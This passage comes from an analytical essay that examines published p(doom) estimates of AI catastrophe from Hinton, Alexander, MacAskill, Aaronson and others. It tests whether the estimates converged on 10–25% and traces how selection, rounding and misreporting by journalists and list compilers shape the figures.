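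News reports then made the exchange look like a new estimate. International Business Times listed "Hinton's 10%" and Hubinger's "greater than 10%" as separate estimates without mentioning that Derbyshire had put Hubinger's figure to Hinton. NDTV opened by reporting that Hinton had called *more than* 10% a reasonable estimate, although it quotes him endorsing 10%. A reader could easily mistake Hinton's lack of objection to Hubinger's estimate for a second, independent estimate.

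### What Pichai told Fridman

Lex Fridman gave Sundar Pichai an even clearer anchor in June 2025, when he said his own p(doom) was about 10% and then asked for Pichai's. People have since credited the 10% to Pichai, but the only estimate in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sundar Pichai* is Fridman's.

Pichai answered that it is very hard to get all of humanity to work together, but that if p(doom) were really high, people would at some point unite to bring it down. He called this "a self-modulating aspect", and it made him optimistic even though he thought the underlying risk was "actually pretty high".

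Pichai's answer is compatible with 10%, but also with many other numbers. If the underlying risk is 50% and people have an 80% chance of averting it, the overall risk is 10%. If they have a 98% chance, it is 1%. Pichai never gave a number, so we can't say whether Fridman's influenced him.

Pichai's argument could lead someone to a moderate estimate without an anchor. Suppose the risk would be 40% if nobody responded, and each percentage point of p(doom) that the public believes in lowers it by 0.8 percentage points. If everyone believed the risk was 1%, they would do little and it would be about 39%. If everyone believed it was 40%, they would respond so strongly that it would fall to 8%. Only a belief of about 22% would turn out to be correct. Nobody has measured how strongly people would respond, so the belief that would actually prove correct could be far outside the 10–25% band.

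### Is a rough number better than none?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in 2024 that estimates like these are too unreliable to guide policy. We can get a probability by counting similar past cases, by deducing it from a well-tested theory, or by personal judgement. AI catastrophe has no past cases and no such theory, which leaves only judgement. A forecaster's good record on short-term questions doesn't help much, because it can't show whether they can estimate the chance of rare and unprecedented events well.

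*Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) quotes their conclusion that forecasters "aren’t drawing on any special knowledge, evidence, or models" that would make their hunches more credible than anyone else's. Shendruk calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign" and adds that combining many baseless numbers only produces another baseless number. Her own article shows how loosely people handle these figures, because it quotes Hubinger's estimate for the next decade and then describes it as a chance of destruction by 2030, shortening the period from ten years to about four.

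*An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* surveys techniques that range from structured interviews with experts to simple models and fault trees, which trace how smaller failures could combine into a large one. It finds benefits and limitations in each. These methods can reveal which assumption two people disagree about, as Carlsmith's six steps do, but they can't confirm that the final number is right. Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore correct that no p(doom) has the standing of a weather forecast. But hunches aren't all equally good, because someone who understands how companies train AI systems can judge at least some of the steps better than someone who doesn't.

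The usual defence of p(doom) is that words are even vaguer. In 1951 American intelligence analysts warned of a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would attack Yugoslavia. When Sherman Kent, one of their senior colleagues, asked what odds they had in mind, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. Hinton, according to News, uses his 10–20% to convey that people should take the possibility of extinction seriously. If he gave only the words, some listeners would think he meant 80%. From the number, they can at least learn that his public estimate is far from both LeCun's and Yampolskiy's, although they can't learn much about whether he is more worried than someone who says 25%.

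Harford, an economics columnist at the Financial Times, describes how the psychologist Philip Tetlock found that many experts made predictions too vague for anyone to check. Tetlock's remedy was to define the event, set a deadline and wait, which Harford says "is not wholly satisfactory" when the event is everyone's death. Tetlock now works on the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, in which AI systems forecast AI disasters of many sizes, starting with the loss of a thousand lives or a billion pounds. People will be able to check the forecasts of smaller disasters, and may learn something from the results about the larger ones.

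So far, those systems put the chance that AI kills about a tenth of humanity below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050. These forecasts are well below the 10–25% band, but they aren't independent of human opinion, because the systems learned from text that people wrote. Harford doubts that even an accurate number would be enough. He recalls a mainframe maker that carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but didn't ask whether people would want it in mainframes or laptops.

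## Counting who moved into and out of the band

If prominent people moved towards 10–25% after 2023, their later estimates should differ from their earlier ones. Only eight people appear to have given two estimates for roughly the same outcome where it is clear which came first. One of the eight moved into the band, none moved out, and the spread of their estimates hardly changed.

### The list of March 2023

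Scott Alexander's list makes a good baseline because he published it on 13 March 2023, the day before OpenAI released GPT-4. The original essay, *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* (2023), has eight entries, six for individuals and two for groups. The groups are the median machine-learning researcher (5–10%) and the average person working on alignment. Alexander put his own estimate at around 33%.

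| Person | March 2023 | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Scott Aaronson | 2% | 5–50% (October 2026), for a broader question |
| William MacAskill | 3% | 1–10% (2025) |
| Paul Christiano | 10–20% | 15% within three years (September 2026) |
| Scott Alexander | 33% | 20% (after April 2025) |
| Eli Lifland | 35% | None for the same question |
| Holden Karnofsky | 50% | None |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Over 90% | Above 95% (undated) |

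Only Christiano's estimate was in the 10–25% band. The middle half of the seven estimates ran from 3% to 50%, a range of 3.5 units in log-odds, about three times the width of the band.

In August 2026, Lifland, a forecaster, said he was "less than 50%" that a misaligned AI would kill all humans, according to AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). He thought that keeping people alive would take such an AI very little effort, since it could move them all to Antarctica. The "less than 50%" estimate assumes that a misaligned AI is already in a position to kill everyone, so it can't replace his 35%. Someone who compared the two figures directly might record an increase that Lifland never expressed.

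The estimate from Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, has a similar problem. Alexander noted that Karnofsky's 50% was an answer only to "a somewhat related question". Some lists now give Karnofsky's estimate as 10–90%, but that comes from an August 2022 post in which he said he had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of an AI takeover below 10% or above 90%, assuming that powerful AI arrived soon. He was describing how confident other people should be, and the post is also older than Alexander's list.

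### Aaronson's 2%

In early 2023, while working on safety at OpenAI, the theoretical computer scientist Aaronson wrote that he might accept up to a 2% risk of existential catastrophe in exchange for the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He called this his "Faust parameter", but some readers mistook it for his p(doom), and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asked him why he thought the risk was so low. If the 2% is read that way, Aaronson seems to have changed his mind more than almost anyone, from 2% to 5–50%.

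In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, Aaronson replied that the answer depended on the question. He gave about a 2% chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central causal role in human extinction. Readers had earlier wrongly attributed the same number to him as an estimate of something broader. He may have anchored on it, although he might have chosen 2% anyway.

In the same post, Aaronson put the chance of an existential catastrophe from any cause in the coming century "way higher than 2%". He expected AI to be involved somehow in any such catastrophe, because it would be part of everything people did. His 5–50% in October 2026 covered every way humans might doom themselves with AI playing a causal role, and he said the answer depended on the definition of doom. That question is close to the broader one he had already answered with "way higher than 2%" in 2023, so his two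 published figures don't show that he became more worried.

His latest range, 5–50%, is hard to classify. Its midpoint is 27.5%, just above the band, when calculated in percentages, but about 19%, inside the band, when calculated in log-odds.

### MacAskill's four possible figures

In a 2022 book, MacAskill put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI this century at 3%. Later, on the 80,000 Hours podcast, he put the existential risk from AI at 1–10%. He called this "optimistic nowadays" compared with the views of people who are very worried about AI, some of whom put the risk at 70%.

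In a forum discussion of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he repeated the 1–10% and added that it depended on what exactly one meant. The same page offers three other numbers that a careless compiler could attribute to him:

- MacAskill describes takeover risk as "high, but not extremely high (e.g. 1%-40%)", in a summary of a strategic outlook that he shares with several more pessimistic people.
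- Buck Shlegeris paraphrases his view as maybe a 5% chance of takeover.
- Rob Bensinger, who had misunderstood MacAskill's review of the book, explains that he thought "enormously important" might be a polite way to describe a risk of 1 in 10,000.

MacAskill's own range of 1–10% is the best figure to use. Its midpoint in log-odds is 3.2%, almost exactly his starting estimate. Its midpoint in percentages is 5.5%, which would suggest a modest rise, but the range is too wide to establish one.

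### The one person who entered

Of the eight, only Alexander's estimate entered the band. In *My AI Opinions*, written some time after April 2025, he gives a 20% chance that the first AIs too powerful for humans to stop will want to eliminate humanity. His 2023 estimate of 33% was also for everyone dying, so the two figures are reasonably comparable.

The change is small, at 0.7 in log-odds, and Alexander said in 2023 that he went "back and forth more than I can really justify".

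Alexander is also in the band only because he doesn't count every existential catastrophe as doom. If the first unstoppable AIs don't eliminate humanity, he sees a further 30% chance that something else permanently curtails human potential, such as an abhorrent regime that controls the AI, or a nuclear war on the way to superintelligence. On the broader definition, his estimate would be:

0.20 + 0.80 × 0.30 = 0.44, or 44%

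He thinks there is a 40% chance that the United States and China will agree to a well-designed pause in AI development. He doesn't cut his p(doom) by the same 40%, from 20% to 12%, because pauses are more likely in worlds that were already safer and a pause may only delay the catastrophe. His real figures are a few points above 20% without a pause and a few points below when he allows for one. He rounds both to 20% because people get annoyed by exact numbers such as 18%.

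In *My AI Opinions*, Alexander also admits to a possible "over-attachment to a certain number with socially useful properties", one that sounds neither too high nor too low. This is rare direct testimony that social considerations may keep an estimate in the band, but it better explains why he might stay at 20% than why he came down from 33%.

### Eight people at two dates

| Person | First figure | Latest figure | Outcome | Result |
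|---|---|---|---|---|
| MacAskill | 3% (2022) | 1–10% (2025) | AI takeover, then existential risk from AI | Stayed out |
| Hinton | 10–20% (June 2024) | 10–20% (August 2026) | Existential threat, then unspecified doom | Stayed in |
| Musk | 10% or 20% (March 2024) | 10% (2025) | End of humanity, then "like Terminator" | Stayed in |
| Amodei | 10–25% (2023) | 25% (2025) | Civilisation-scale catastrophe, then things going "really, really badly" | Stayed in |
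| Christiano | 22% (April 2023) | 15% within three years (2026) | Takeover, then irreversible loss of control | Stayed in |
| Alexander | 33% (2023) | 20% (after April 2025) | AI kills everyone | Entered |
| Kokotajlo | 70% (2023) | 70–80% (2025) | Unspecified doom | Stayed out |
| Yampolskiy | 99.999999% (2024) | 99.99% (cited in 2026) | Extinction | Stayed out |

The table leaves out many well-known people. Bengio has only one dated figure, LeCun has replaced his number with a comparison, and Carlsmith's later statements are only lower bounds. Hendrycks had already left the band by 2023.

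Even these eight pairs aren't perfect matches. Christiano set a deadline only for his later figure, and he didn't claim to have a model that gives "precise or stable estimates". One commenter argued that his new position on OpenAI's nonprofit board had softened his tone, while another found the statement stark compared with his earlier writing.

Four of the eight were in the band at the first date and five at the latest. To measure the spread, each estimate has to go into log-odds, with a range represented by its midpoint on that scale:

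| Person | First | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| MacAskill | −3.5 | −3.4 |
| Hinton | −1.8 | −1.8 |
| Musk | −1.8 | −2.2 |
| Amodei | −1.6 | −1.1 |
| Christiano | −1.3 | −1.7 |
| Alexander | −0.7 | −1.4 |
| Kokotajlo | +0.8 | +1.1 |
| Yampolskiy | +18.4 | +9.2 |

With eight people, the lower quartile is halfway between the second and third lowest values, and the upper quartile is halfway between the sixth and seventh. The quartiles are −1.8 and +0.1 at the first date, an interquartile range of 1.9 units, and −2.0 and 0.0 at the latest date, a range of 2.0 units. The increase of 0.1 units is far smaller than the uncertainty in any of these figures.

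Other ways of treating the ranges make little difference, but adding Aaronson does:

| Method | People | In the band | Interquartile range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds midpoints | 8 | 4, then 5 | 1.9, then 2.0 |
| Percentage midpoints | 8 | 4, then 5 | 1.8, then 2.0 |
| Without anyone who gave a range | 3 | 1, then 2 | Too few people |
| Aaronson added, log-odds midpoints | 9 | 4, then 6 | 2.7, then 2.0 |
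| Aaronson added, percentage midpoints | 9 | 4, then 5 | 2.7, then 2.0 |

Including Aaronson reduces the spread by about a quarter, but this apparent convergence comes entirely from comparing his answer to a narrow question in 2023 with his answer to a broad one in 2026. Pairing Hinton's independent impression from June 2024 (over 50%) with the 10–20% he gave in 2026 would likewise create a second entrant.

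One entry and no exits is also very little evidence. If one person crosses the edge of the band and either direction is equally likely, there is a 50% chance that the crossing is an entry. The people who stayed outside the band didn't clearly move closer to it either. MacAskill barely moved, Kokotajlo moved slightly away, and Yampolskiy's estimate is so close to 100% that the number of nines in it makes little difference.

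### Thirty-nine estimates

Volunteers maintain a larger public table online, which listed 39 people at the end of November 2026. It includes a former head of the US Federal Trade Commission, a video-game streamer and several journalists as well as AI researchers.

| Estimate | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Wholly below 10% | 6 | 15% |
| Wholly within 10–25% | 7 | 18% |
| Wholly between 25% and 50% | 0 | 0% |
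| 50% or more | 13 | 33% |
| Range only partly in the band | 10 | 26% |
| Only "above 0%" or "above 10%" | 3 | 8% |

The seven in the band are Amodei, Bengio, Hinton, Ord, Lex Fridman, Vitalik Buterin (co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum) and Lina Khan (the former trade commissioner). Hinton's entry gives both of his figures. Using his independent impression instead would put six people in the band and 14 at 50% or more.

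Replacing each range with its midpoint puts nine people in the band if the midpoints are calculated in percentages and 11 if they are calculated in log-odds. Dropping the three lower bounds and the ranges that are only partly in the band leaves 26 people, seven of whom (27%) are in the band. Even counting everyone whose answer is compatible with the band, the total would be 20 of 39.

Among the 36 people who gave more than a lower bound like "above 10%", the median estimate is about 24% with percentage midpoints and 19% with log-odds midpoints, both within the band. But the interquartile range runs from about 9% to 73%, or 3.3 units in log-odds. A reporter could truthfully write that the typical estimate is around 20%, although only a minority of the people on the list gave an estimate near that.

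The list is also a poor guide to opinion in 2026. Fourteen of its entries are dated 2022 to 2024, and nine are undated. Only five are dated 2026 (below 1%, 5%, 5–50%, above 10% and 50%), and none of those is wholly within the 10–25% band. Shane Legg's answer is from 2011 but is dated May 2025, when an editor looked it up.

### What newspapers repeat

In September 2026, Scribner gave readers estimates from five people. Those from Musk, Amodei and Hinton were in the band, and those from Yampolskiy and LeCun were at the extremes. Three out of five (60%) is a much larger share than seven out of 39 (18%).

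A preference for some figures over others could produce this difference without anyone changing their mind. Suppose editors choose from the 39 people on the list and are k times as likely to print an estimate in the band as one outside it. Then:

odds of being in the band, in print = k × odds of being in the band, on the list

The odds are 3 to 2 in print and 7 to 32 on the list, so k is about 6.9. Five names are too few for a precise estimate, but editors could favour the band this strongly without a deliberate policy. Hinton, Musk and Amodei are among the most famous people on the list, and fame alone could explain the difference.

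These counts support only one of the three senses of convergence, quotation, and only in part. Figures in the band are much more common in the press than on the list, but the claim also requires their share to have grown. TechRadar's April 2024 article had also quoted three people in the band, with the same two people, Yampolskiy and LeCun, at the extremes. Two articles are too few to establish whether the share grew, but there is no sign of a rise between them. The eight pairs of statements don't support narrowing and include only one small case of movement.

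### How selection fills the band

Which estimates get counted depends first on whom people ask. In 2023, Alexander warned that his list made it look as if only Yudkowsky was above 50%, which he said wasn't true. He was having trouble thinking of other pessimists whom readers would know and who had "publicly given a specific number".

AI safety podcasts, by contrast, underrepresent low estimates. The Effective Altruism Forum user bardoonii collected estimates from these shows and acknowledged that most guests already take the problem seriously. People who reject the whole framing, such as LeCun, were largely missing, and bardoonii asked readers for episodes with guests whose estimates were below 5%.

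The next filter is whether people answer with a number. Altman, Hassabis and Ibrahim gave only "above zero", and someone who thinks the question is silly has even less reason to pick a percentage. Lists can also attract people eager to give one. When Yampolskiy posted his 99.999999% in March 2024, he linked to the *List of p(doom) values* from PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to AI development.

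The people who compile lists of estimates then decide which statements to use and whom to leave out. PauseAI ranks 22 named people from most to least worried. Only LeCun ranks below its entry for superforecasters, because Andreessen and Booch, who would also rank below it, aren't on the list. The middle two are Lifland and Alexander, whose estimates in 2023 were 35% and 33%. Neither is on the list of 39, which is one reason nobody on that list falls between 25% and 50%. Shlegeris, who put the chance of a takeover at 35%, is missing from both lists.

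Moderately high numbers also suit a news story. An estimate of 0.1% won't alarm many readers, and many will dismiss 99.99% as a crank's view, while a Nobel laureate's 10–20% is frightening and believable. Speakers may also understate their estimates to sound reasonable, so someone who privately thinks catastrophe is 60% likely might say 20%. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, MacAskill worried about people "lowballing what they actually expect to happen" because even the lower figure sounds so extreme, and his host said that lower figures seem more reasonable and persuasive, though they were discussing how fast technology might advance.

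Finally, journalists keep repeating old figures as if they were new. In the September 2026 article, Scribner gave Amodei's estimate as 10–25%, the range Amodei had used in 2023. Another Axios article that week gave 25%, his figure from 2025. Amodei had by then stopped giving an estimate, but a reader who saw both articles might think he had just revised it.

Outdated entries can also hide real changes. The list of 39 still gives Christiano's May 2023 estimate of 50% and omits his 2026 figures. PauseAI places Alexander well above Bengio, who said 20%, so it evidently still uses Alexander's old estimate of 33%. A reader of PauseAI's list would miss the only person in the two-date comparison who entered the band.
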